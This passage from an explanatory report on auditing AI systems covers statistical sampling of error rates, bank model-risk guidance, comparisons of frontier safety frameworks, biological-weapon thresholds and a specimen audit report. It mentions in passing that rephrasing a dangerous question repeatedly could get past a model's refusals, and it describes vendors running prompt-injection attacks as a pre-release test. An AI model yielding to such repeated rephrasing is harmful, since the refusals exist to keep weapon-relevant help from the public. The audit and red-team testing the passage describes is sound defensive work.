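The smallest useful sample is the one that is just big enough if the auditor finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is correct is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independently chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the auditor wants a system at the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of such a clean result:

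> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. *n* is about 598 for firm A's limit of 0.5% and about 2,995 for firm B's limit of 0.1%. As a shortcut, an auditor can divide 3 by the limit, which gives 600 and 3,000.

These minimum samples take little work to test, but good systems will often fail because the test allows no errors. A system with a true error rate of 0.2%, well within firm A's limit, would fail a test of 598 decisions about 70% of the time. With 3,000 decisions, firm A can allow up to eight errors, and the same system would fail only about 15% of the time.

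Testing fairly against firm B's stricter limit takes a lot of work. Even a system with an error rate of 0.05%, half of what firm B allows, would fail the 2,995-decision test more than three times in four. For that system to pass about four times in five, firm B would have to test about 19,500 decisions and allow 12 errors. At three minutes per decision, checking them would take one person 975 hours.

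### What the calculation assumes

The calculation only works if the sample is random and the claims in it resemble the ones the system will decide next year. The system must also stay the same, errors must be independent of one another, and the people checking the decisions must recognise errors.

The verdict can change if these assumptions are slightly off. If the checkers overlooked three errors, making the true count nine, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 0.52% and the system fails at firm A. It also fails there if the average error costs $600 instead of $400, because firm A's limit then drops to 0.33%. An auditor should therefore examine the estimated cost per error and how well the checkers agree.

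The word "accepts" also needs a definition. At an error rate of exactly 0.5%, firm A would lose more than $400,000 in about half of all years, because the number of errors varies. If its board means at most a 5% chance of exceeding that loss, the limit has to be about 0.47%. For firm B it would be about 0.09%. The adjustment is small here, but it grows when errors cluster.

### Harm to people outside the firm

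The $400 covers only what an error costs the insurer. A firm that sets its limit from its own losses can leave out what customers lose, such as when someone whose claim is wrongly refused may have to borrow money for a new roof. If each error also cost a customer $1,500, firm A's 1,000 permitted errors would cost its customers $1.5 million a year. If firm A applied its $400,000 to the combined loss of $1,900 per error, its error limit would drop to about 0.1% and the system would fail.

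Some errors save the insurer money, such as wrongly refusing a claim when the customer never complains. A risk appetite expressed as the insurer's own losses sets no limit on such errors.

The COSO paper inadvertently illustrates the problem. Rittenberg and Martens describe a company that ignored many health and safety rules and paid the fines when they came. They criticise it for overlooking the risk that the government would shut it down. They ask companies to consider shareholders' interests, but they don't mention the workers in this example.

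Where a law sets a numerical limit or bans something outright, a firm must comply whatever its risk appetite. But neither the EU AI Act nor New York City's hiring law sets a minimum score, so a firm could comply with either and still leave others to bear most of the harm.

It is better to give harm to outsiders its own limit, in its own units. The bank did this when it limited the number of customers who lose money instead of the amount the bank loses. It can go further by asking customers what they would accept, and by setting a separate limit for each group so that good results in English don't offset bad ones in Spanish. A board can still choose a lenient limit, but the leniency is easier to see, and harder to approve without question, when the limit is written as "200 customers" instead of "$80,000".

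### Rare disasters and errors that come together

An average cost per error works badly when one error can be far worse than the rest. Suppose that once in ten million decisions, the system sends the insurer's whole file of medical records to a stranger, at a cost of $100 million. With 200,000 decisions a year, that would happen about once every 50 years, so the average cost is $2 million a year, five times firm A's entire limit. A test of 3,000 decisions would have a 0.03% chance of including such an error.

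Testing more doesn't solve this. To show with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below one in ten million, the auditor would need about 30 million decisions without a leak, or 150 years of the insurer's business. For such risks, an auditor does better to look at ordinary controls, such as whether the system can open the whole file. AI developers' thresholds for severe risks avoid the same difficulty because they are based on what a model can do instead of how often it does it.

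Errors that share a cause are more common. Suppose the 3,000 test decisions came from 300 claims, each worded ten different ways. If the system misreads one version of a claim, it will probably misread others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions per claim and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same). With ten versions and a ρ of 0.5, the 3,000 decisions provide only as much evidence as about 545 independent ones. Firm A needs 598, so even a perfect score would not be enough.

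Shared causes also affect the losses themselves. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 10% for a single month, the insurer would make about 1,700 errors and lose about $670,000, well over firm A's limit for the whole year. Banks faced the same problem on a larger scale before the 2008 crisis. Rittenberg and Martens argue that a clearly communicated appetite for mortgage-backed investments would probably have led boards to ask what would happen if mortgages failed together. That may be optimistic, since a board can state its appetite and still trust the wrong model. But it is still worth asking what would happen if an AI system made many errors at once, and an auditor can ask for a separate limit on losses in any one week or from any one cause.

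### Vague statements and moving limits

A company can have a risk appetite statement that rules nothing out. Rittenberg and Martens accept that words like "low" are clear enough for some organisations, but warn that such statements are vague and can be hard to communicate and implement. Some companies instead plot each risk on a coloured grid of likelihood and severity, and move the colour bands to show a higher or lower appetite. A risk can then go from red to amber without any change to the system, so an auditor should ask who moved the bands and when.

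It helps if the auditor requires management to give a number for every important statement of risk appetite and explain how the number follows from the statement. If management can't say how many missed reports are compatible with a "low" appetite, its work is unfinished, and the auditor should return the statement before testing anything.

An organization can pass an audit more directly by moving a limit after a bad result. In the COSO paper's example of a university with a shrinking budget, teaching evaluations should not fall by more than 5%. If they do, Rittenberg and Martens expect the university to reassess its strategy and its risk appetite rather than simply adjust the appetite. The distinction is sensible but thin, because a reassessment can also lead to a looser limit.

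Fixing the limit and the test in advance, with a dated approval from the board, makes any later change to them visible. If the board has a good reason for the change, the audit report can give the result against both the old and new versions.

The criteria also need to set the number of attempts. A system whose error rate sits exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing any one test. If the firm orders ten tests with fresh samples and reports the best, the chance of at least one pass rises to as much as 40%.

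Pay can add to the pressure. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to argue for a looser limit. Rittenberg and Martens want boards to check that pay schemes fit the risk appetite. Fixing limits early stops a board from choosing an easy one after the audit, but the board can still choose one beforehand, especially if the supplier has already shown it the test results.

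### What bank regulators already ask for

US bank regulators have published guidance since 2011 on how banks should manage errors in the models they use for lending, trading and accounting. It is the most developed precedent for setting limits of this kind. Much of what people write about it is out of date because three federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with a shorter version, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on SR 11-7, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), so references to it will probably remain in policies and contracts for years.

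Like the six steps above, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lets the bank set the limit. Staff compare a model's output with actual outcomes. If the errors persistently fall outside the bank's own "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. For example, a bank might decide beforehand how big a gap it will accept between the predicted and actual shares of borrowers who default.

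The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. A junior analyst may notice that the one-in-ten figure has no evidence behind it, but if nobody has to listen, the bank will keep using it.

Two other points carry over well to AI. Banks should assess risk across all their models together, because several models may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time. And internal auditors generally evaluate whether the bank manages its models rigorously instead of repeating the validators' work, which fits the IIA's division of labour.

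The new guidance sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also dropped the old guidance's explicit expectations about the board's role, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank that wants to require board approval of AI limits will have to base that rule on another source, such as COSO or the Basel Committee.

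More importantly for the bank's assistant, the guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. It would apply to a statistical model that scores loan applicants, but not to a language model that answers customers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

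On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI, which it calls "super intelligence". In it, the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and does not require banks to define a separate appetite for it. Losses from the bank's assistant would count towards existing categories such as operational or compliance risk. An auditor who finds no "AI risk appetite statement" at a US bank should therefore check the limits for those categories before reporting a gap.

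A shared risk appetite for AI and human errors is practical because a customer who loses money to a thief doesn't care whether an AI assistant or an employee missed the report. But a broad limit can hide a bad system. If a bank accepts $5 million a year in operational losses and usually has $3 million, the assistant could cause another $1.5 million without anyone having to act. The bank can avoid this by giving the assistant its own tolerance under the shared appetite.

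The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, whatever the technology. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that a board may still choose to set an AI risk appetite. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, which an average error rate would not show. It creates no new requirements for banks, and most of its suggestions use words like "may" and "could".

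State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. An examiner who asks where the 90% came from should get the board's figure of 200 customers, the evidence for the one-in-ten estimate, and the date the board approved the limit.

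## Whether self-built frameworks can be compared across firms

Suppose two banks each truthfully announce that their AI assistant has "passed an independent audit of how it handles fraud reports". A customer who reads both announcements won't know which assistant is more likely to get a stolen card blocked, because the audits can differ in four ways.

| Part | Question | First bank | Second bank |
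|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which risks does the audit cover? | Missed fraud reports in English and Spanish | Missed fraud reports in English |
| Measurement | How does the auditor test for them? | Share of reports handed over within two replies | Share of reports handed over at any point |
| Pass mark | What result is good enough? | 90% | 80% |
| Strength of evidence | How sure can a reader be? | The auditor relabelled 4,000 real conversations | The auditor checked the bank's own figures for 100 test messages |

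If the second bank's assistant hands over 96% of reports in English and 70% in Spanish, the auditor will never see the 70%.

Two firms with the same pass mark can reach opposite verdicts on the same AI system if they measure its performance differently. Suppose two banks each require an assistant to hand at least 90% of fraud reports to a human, but the first counts only handovers within two replies, while the second counts any handover. Out of 1,000 reports, the assistant hands over 880 within two replies and another 70 later, after the customer has repeated the problem. It would score 88% and fail the first bank's audit, but score 95% and pass the second's.

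The pass marks differ too, so a score of 85% fails at the first bank and passes at the second. But if that 85% comes from 100 test messages, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, and the true rate could be below 80%. The first bank's 4,000 conversations give a much smaller margin of error. The comparison also depends on who produced the evidence and what the auditor was allowed to see. These could be rated using the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. At the second level, for example, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements than at the first.

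Some of these differences are easier to correct for than others. If both reports give the actual score, a reader can ignore the banks' pass marks and apply a stricter one. A reader can also discount weak evidence. But nobody can use the second bank's 95% to work out how many customers got through within two replies, unless the bank goes back to its logs. And if the auditor didn't test Spanish, there is no result to adjust.

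### Twelve frameworks side by side

Frontier safety frameworks are the best-documented case, because developers publish them and anyone can check a comparison against the originals. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025.

Two studies compare the texts of twelve companies' frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements each framework contains and quotes the passages. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, score each company's framework in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

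The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores thirteen companies on how much they disclose.

| Study | Sample | Scoring method | Result | Texts or practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 12 frameworks | Checks for nine elements, without scores | Six frameworks have all nine | Texts |
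| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, each from 0% to 100% | 8% to 34%, median 18% | Texts |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | Seven experts grade six domains, using 37 indicators | 0.33 to 2.66, where an A is 4.0 | Some practice, mostly as companies describe it |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | 100 indicators of disclosure | 14 to 95 out of 100, average about 41 | What companies disclose |

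Of the two studies of framework texts, METR's checked whether each framework covers a subject at all, while SaferAI's, by Stelling and colleagues, scored how much the company commits to. METR reports that all twelve frameworks contain something on accountability, such as oversight by a board or by outsiders. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%. Both findings can be right, so a developer could quote the first and a critic the second about the same document.

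Only the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine of METR's elements. No other company scored higher than any of these six in SaferAI's ratings, so the two methods roughly agree on which frameworks contain the most. But the six SaferAI scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 18% for Microsoft, a difference that a checklist of elements doesn't show.

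SaferAI gives a framework 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% on one it partly addresses and 50% on one it moderately addresses. The scoring is strict about wording, so a framework that says "we may consider" a measure scores lower than one that says "we will". Low scores were to be expected, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. It is more useful to compare a framework with what other AI companies already do. A framework that matched the best existing score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median.

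Scores were especially low for risk tolerance, with every company below 25% on defining the maximum risk it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Outsiders therefore often cannot compare two developers' risk limits, because neither has stated one clearly.

The ranking depends partly on SaferAI's decision to give equal weight to four subjects: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. If governance were left out, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, would fall from third place to fifth. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, and it publishes the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it treated G42 generously.

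Neither study shows what the companies do in practice. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Some companies may also be more careful than their published frameworks suggest. Companies score higher for including a commitment and making it specific, so a developer can do well with a precise threshold that is far too high to catch anything.

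### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to capture more of what companies do in practice. Its index uses safety benchmark results, publicly reported incidents and news reports as well as company documents. It also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Experts then graded the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

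Most of this evidence still comes from the companies, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so a C could mean that every expert gave a C or that half gave an A and half an F.

Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own aims. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and another is whether the company filled in the institute's survey. A developer could have excellent safeguards and lose marks on both. Every index requires someone to decide what to include, but a reader who disagrees with these aims may find the domain grades more useful than the total.

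The transparency index measures only how much companies disclose. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. One indicator is whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, so a lenient threshold can earn as much credit as a strict one. A high score means that outsiders have more information, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe.

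How the researchers got their information may have affected the scores. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports, and Wan and colleagues gathered the information on the other six. The seven that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. This may be because open companies are more willing to write reports, or because a company finds information in its own files that an outsider misses.

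Comparisons over time are no easier. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers had changed many of the indicators and added companies in between. Some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its energy use for training in 2024 but not in 2025. It is hard to say how much of the rest comes from the new indicators. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of its indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use, so OpenAI's drop from C+ to C since the winter may partly reflect the additions.

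### When raters look at the same company

The studies overlap, so they give some idea of how much assessors can disagree about one company. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. SaferAI's researchers say the results differ because they scored only the framework, where Meta makes firmer commitments, while the others also counted things like safety research.

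OpenAI's results vary even more. It comes second in both SaferAI's ranking and the Future of Life Institute's. But among the six companies in all three editions of the transparency index, it was second to last in 2025. Amazon ranked above it that year, although SaferAI gave Amazon's framework little more than half of OpenAI's score. These rankings could all be right, because a company can publish a fairly detailed safety framework and still say little about its training data.

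Agreement between raters can also mislead. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both ranked Anthropic's framework first, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so the two rankings are not fully independent. The institute's experts gave Anthropic a B-, which sounds much better than SaferAI's 34%. Part of the gap may come from timing, since SaferAI scored the May 2025 version, which Anthropic had replaced before the institute's experts started grading.

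One could separate the auditors' influence from that of the criteria by giving the bank's assistant to five audit firms in three rounds. In the first round, each firm would use its own criteria. In the second, all five would use the bank's criteria but design their own tests. In the third, they would also use the same tests, but each would draw its own samples. If the verdicts differed in the first round and agreed in the second, the differences would have come from the criteria. If the verdicts still differed in the third, a shared standard alone wouldn't help much.

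Some disagreement would probably survive all three rounds. When Davis and colleagues screened documents for their review of AI audits, reviewers who only had to decide whether each document was relevant agreed on 82% of the first 50. Deciding whether a customer's vague complaint counts as a fraud report is at least as hard. SaferAI's researchers reviewed one another's scores until few disagreements remained, which makes the scores more consistent but doesn't show how much two separate teams' scores would have differed.

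### One threshold in six versions

Almost every framework mentions biological weapons, so the thresholds for them should be the easiest to compare. The table paraphrases the main threshold at each of six developers. Five come from METR's December 2025 collection, and the sixth comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version). Some also cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

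| Developer | Whom the model would help | Compared with what | What crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | "Significantly" helping them make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" help in creating a known threat |
| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
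| Amazon | People who aren't experts | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Enabling them to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon |
| Microsoft ("high" level) | People with, for example, a science degree | Not stated | "Meaningful uplift" in making and using a known weapon |
| xAI | Not stated | Nothing | Answering at least 1 in 20 restricted questions |

The developers worry about similar people, but they measure against different baselines, which alone could change whether a model is judged too risky to release without safeguards. In a hypothetical trial, 10% of novices complete a difficult laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 25% with whatever is freely available today, and 30% with the new model. The model adds 20 percentage points over OpenAI's baseline but only 5 over Amazon's, if "existing tools" includes other companies' free chatbots. OpenAI might then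 have to add safeguards, while Amazon could release the same model without them. Amazon's baseline would also rise whenever anyone released a better free model, so a model that crosses its threshold today might not cross it next year.

Neither company specifies how many points make help "meaningful" or "material", so two honest auditors could disagree about whether the 20 points qualify.

xAI avoids this problem by using a number, which an auditor can check. But the number measures how often the model refuses, not how much it could help. A model that knows little biology and answers everything would fail, while a brilliant one that answers 4% of dangerous questions would pass. Someone who rephrased a question 50 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer from the second model, if each attempt were independent. The questions also come from an internal benchmark, so a rival's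 4% on its own questions would mean something else.

A developer's threshold can also change from one year to the next. The Anthropic policy that METR quotes put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the same threshold, while the July 2026 version of that threshold covers chemical and biological weapons and adds the condition about catastrophic damage. The policy's higher threshold used to concern substantial help for state weapons programmes, but now concerns models that can replace scarce specialists in developing new weapons, which the policy defines as weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The new wording is more precise, but an auditor who found "threshold not reached" in both 2025 and 2026 could not conclude that nothing had changed.

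### What happens when a model crosses the line

Two developers can set the same threshold and still have different frameworks, if one must stop on reaching it and the other only has to write a report. The first versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company changed this commitment in February 2026, arguing mainly that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

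For each threshold, Anthropic's policy now lists the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its competitors do and, separately, those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. For models that could help develop new biological weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry goes further and would probably require security that could stop even well-resourced thieves from stealing the model. An auditor could therefore pass Anthropic against its own plan but fail it against its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also warns that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is.

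A reader comparing frameworks also needs to know whether each developer treats uncertain results as reaching a risk level or falling below it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous abilities in three areas, including cybersecurity. In a later announcement, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" that a model had reached Critical, the highest level for cybersecurity. A less cautious developer that waited for proof could look at the same results and report that the model was still below Critical.

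### Clean SOC 2 reports after different tests

Anyone can read the frontier frameworks, but most company audits are private. Verma and colleagues note that organisations carry out internal audits in different ways and rarely share the results with outsiders. A bank, for example, usually has to rely on a SOC 2 report to assess its suppliers.

The Cloud Security Alliance has claimed that two AI vendors can both hold clean SOC 2 reports after quite different tests of their AI. Its note is weak evidence by itself because it promotes the alliance's own AI Controls Matrix and cites vendors. The AICPA's rules are better evidence, and they support the claim.

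Suppose vendor A runs 500 prompt-injection attacks before every release and blocks the release if more than five succeed, while vendor B's security manager reads the model developer's safety documents once a year. Both vendors list these activities as controls under the same criterion, and both auditors confirm that staff did what the company described. Each auditor also has to judge whether the control is good enough to meet the criterion, and a strict auditor might reject vendor B's. But many of the criteria refer to the company's own objectives, and vendor B may never have promised its customers anything about prompt injection, so it could get the same unqualified opinion as vendor A.

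This shows only that it can happen. To find out how often it does, a researcher would need a large collection of SOC 2 reports, and companies restrict who may read them. Until somebody gets that access, claims about how common the problem is deserve some suspicion, especially from organisations that sell or promote an alternative.

The claim is also less damaging than it sounds, because a bank can tell the vendors apart by reading both type 2 reports, though not from the opinions alone. It will see 500 attacks in one report and a yearly reading session in the other. A bank that only asks whether a vendor has a clean SOC 2 will miss this difference.

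Identical tests can also be a bad sign. If an accounting firm reused its tests for a payroll company in its report on a chatbot company, the two reports would be easy to compare, but the second would miss most of what can go wrong with a chatbot.

### What sustainability ratings show

Investors have faced a similar problem for years, because the agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record often disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six of these agencies and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between pairs of them, where 1 would mean that their ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

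They then divided the disagreement into three parts: scope, measurement and weight. Agencies differ in scope when they count different things, for example if one includes lobbying and another leaves it out. They differ in measurement when they judge the same thing differently, for example if one assesses how a company treats its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. They differ in weight when they disagree about how much each item should count towards the total.

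| Source of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% |
| Scope | 38% |
| Weight | 6% |

Weight mattered least, although it is the easiest part to argue about because it seems to express people's values. If AI audits were similar, two frameworks with the same list of risks could still produce very different results, and a customer who compared only the lists would miss more than half of the problem. The researchers also found that an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave that company on individual subjects. An auditor who already thinks a developer is careful could make the same mistake.

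The comparison applies best to organisations that rate AI developers, because they too apply different methods to the same companies. It applies less well to self-built frameworks, because each bank applies its framework only to itself, whereas the six agencies rated many of the same companies, which made the calculation possible. The ratings are also scores rather than verdicts, so the study has no equivalent of a pass mark, and it doesn't treat the strength of the evidence as a separate part. The 56% is therefore a reason to examine measurement closely, but it isn't an estimate for AI audits.

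### Whether frameworks need to match

Defenders of self-built frameworks can reply that criteria should fit each firm's own risks, so differences between frameworks matter little. Microsoft makes a version of this argument in a passage that METR quotes. It prefers to define its thresholds with descriptions rather than numbers because descriptions offer flexibility across models and contexts while people are still learning how to assess these risks.

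Cohere's case supports the defenders. It came last in SaferAI's ranking with 8%, partly because its framework leaves out several of the catastrophic risks that SaferAI looks for. The framework concentrates on risks such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. A bank that wants a model for sorting loan documents might reasonably care more about discrimination than about biological weapons, and SaferAI's ranking doesn't measure what that bank needs to know.

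The reply works less well when the harm falls on people outside the firm. If two developers' models could each help someone start an epidemic, the victims have no reason to accept a higher risk from one of them because its board tolerates more risk. Flexibility also helps least where firms have little reason to differ, as in governance. Who can stop a release, and whether anyone independent checks that decision, depends much less on the type of model than a biology test does. Yet Stelling and colleagues found the largest gap in governance, where the median framework scored 20% and the best practices of all twelve combined scored 75%. Differences in the risks firms face can't explain much of that gap.

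The usefulness of a self-built framework also depends on who is using it. The first bank's board wants to know whether the assistant stays within the limit the board set, and a framework written for that bank may be better for checking this than any general standard. But a customer choosing between two banks, or a supervisor looking at fifty, needs results that can be compared. Stelling and colleagues similarly think the frontier frameworks currently work better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

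A firm that relies on the "different risks" argument should be able to say how its risks differ. If the second bank has no Spanish-speaking customers, it can justify its English-only audit by saying so, and readers can check the claim. SaferAI scored only three of the twelve developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, above 10% for explaining why they had left risks out. Cohere said it excluded nuclear and radiological weapons because research on how AI might contribute to them is still immature, but SaferAI gave it little credit for this explanation.

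## How AI audits could be made comparable

Even without a common standard, a bank can publish an audit that outsiders can compare with others by disclosing enough for them to see how its criteria differ from another bank's and, for some differences, to convert one result into the other. Common criteria will take longer because someone has to write them and someone else has to check that auditors follow them. People also disagree about whether it is too early to try.

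### What one firm can do now

The bank should start from a public standard, even if it changes much of the text. For the customer assistant, the GAO's framework is a reasonable choice because it already covers metrics for the whole system. The bank should then list every departure from the standard and give a reason that a reader can check, such as "We left out the practices on training data because we rent the model" rather than "not applicable." Companies certified under ISO/IEC 27001 already write such lists in their statements of applicability, so many auditors know how to review them.

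An audit report should give the measured value separately from the pass mark, preferably as a count. A reader who sees "1,812 of 2,000" can apply a stricter limit or calculate the margin of error, which isn't possible from "pass" alone.

The audit report also has to identify the versions of the model and prompt tested, the dates, the languages and anything left out. Brundage and colleagues want a reason for each exclusion, because an auditor may have run out of money, found that something didn't apply, or met a refusal, which should matter most to readers.

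Finally, the bank discloses who wrote the criteria, when the board approved them and who paid the auditor. It can base some of these disclosures on AEF-1, an early standard that requires evaluators of the most capable models to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company.

The result also needs expiry conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a certificate list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. The bank would have to decide beforehand which changes count as material. A new prompt probably does.

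### A specimen report

Here is what the bank's auditor might publish about the assistant. All the details are invented.

**Hand-over of fraud reports, January to June 2026**

| Measure | English | Spanish | Pass mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over within two replies | 1,880 of 2,000 (94.0% ± 1.0) | 1,812 of 2,000 (90.6% ± 1.3) | At least 90% in each language | English passes, Spanish fails |
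| Gap between the languages | 3.4 points ± 1.6 | | At most 3 points | Fails |
| Handed over at any point | 1,946 of 2,000 (97.3% ± 0.7) | 1,892 of 2,000 (94.6% ± 1.0) | None | None |

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| System | Website assistant, model release 7.2, prompt 31 until 14 April and prompt 32 afterwards (an annex gives results for each) |
| Left out | The mobile app, which had too few conversations, and the model's training data, which the developer refused to show |
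| Starting point | The GAO's AI Accountability Framework |
| Departures | Added the two-reply limit, because the GAO sets none; left out the practices on training data, because the bank rents the model |
| Evidence | Random samples of real conversations; two people labelled each one separately and agreed on 95% |
| Rule for unclear results | A measure passes only if its whole 95% margin of error is on the right side of the limit |
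| Assurance | Reasonable |
| Criteria | The bank's compliance staff wrote them and the board approved them on 4 December 2025, before the first measurement |
| Payment | The bank paid a fixed fee and bought nothing else from the auditor in the past three years |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or when the bank changes the model or prompt |

The assistant fails in Spanish because its true rate could be as low as 89.3%. A bank with a limit of 85% would pass the assistant on the same figures. The last row of results has no pass mark, but it helps readers compare the bank with a competitor that counts a hand-over at any point. If that competitor reports 96% in English from 100 test messages, its margin of error is about 4 points either way, so readers can't tell from the two reports which assistant is better in English.

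A bank may not want to publish a failed audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, the regulator, and giving the public a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. They would also let the company correct factual errors and record its objections, but not rewrite the conclusions.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for a longer report, interview questions, and a chart of who is responsible for what. Its rubric gives separate ratings for how carefully an organisation built a system and how good the results are, which is useful because a careful team can still build a bad system.

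### Questions for someone reading another firm's audit

A bank that receives an AI supplier's audit report can turn the same points into questions.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which public standard did the criteria start from, and what did the firm change? | "Based on NIST and ISO", with no list of changes |
| What value did the auditor measure? | Only a "pass", or a percentage without a count |
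| When did the firm fix the pass mark? | After it had seen the first results |
| Which products, languages and risks did the auditor leave out? | No exclusions at all |
| Which version did the auditor test, and when? | The supplier has changed the model since |
| How uncertain is the result, and how did the auditor treat unclear cases? | A narrow pass from a small sample |
| What did the company refuse to show? | The report describes the auditor's access only as "appropriate" |
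| How many times did the firm run the test? | The report covers only the best attempt |
| Who wrote the criteria, who paid, and what else does the auditor sell to the company? | The auditor also installed the system |

A bank can give an audit less weight if the supplier won't say who paid for it, but has to ask for another test if the auditor never tested the languages the bank's customers speak.

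### A standing standards board

Disclosure lets a patient reader compare two audit reports, but a supervisor of fifty banks needs all the reports to measure the same things. Someone therefore has to decide what the audits should measure.

Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board, a permanent independent body that would write rules for AI audits and keep revising them. They argue that a fixed document goes out of date too quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then gained the ability to read and produce images, so a standard written for the first version would not have covered much of what the later one could do.

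A model can also become riskier without changing. Until early 2023, people correctly assumed that models that only produced text couldn't carry out projects with several stages. Then AutoGPT and similar programs combined several copies of a model to do so. No developer had tested for this ability in its internal audits. A board could add a test for such a risk within months, whereas adding one to a published standard would have to wait for the next edition.

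The proposed board would also have auditors examine how a company builds its AI, as inspectors examine production processes in the pharmaceutical and nuclear industries. Some problems, such as tampering with training data, can be invisible in the finished model. Manheim and colleagues also warn that inconsistent national standards in the drug industry have duplicated work and harmed consumers, especially in poorer countries.

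A board can only give advice unless its decisions are binding, but real authority attracts lobbying from the companies it affects. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that drug regulation has suffered from this kind of industry capture. Brundage and colleagues describe a more concrete design for a body that would supervise auditors of the leading AI developers. The body would be a non-profit that could pay staff more than a government agency can, and a government would approve its standards. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and several governments could appoint and remove its board members. Involving several governments would make it harder for one company or country to capture the body, but they could take years to agree.

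Neither body would necessarily help the bank, because a general AI board would be unlikely to define a hand-over rate for fraud reports. Banking would probably need its own committee.

### Four levels of assurance

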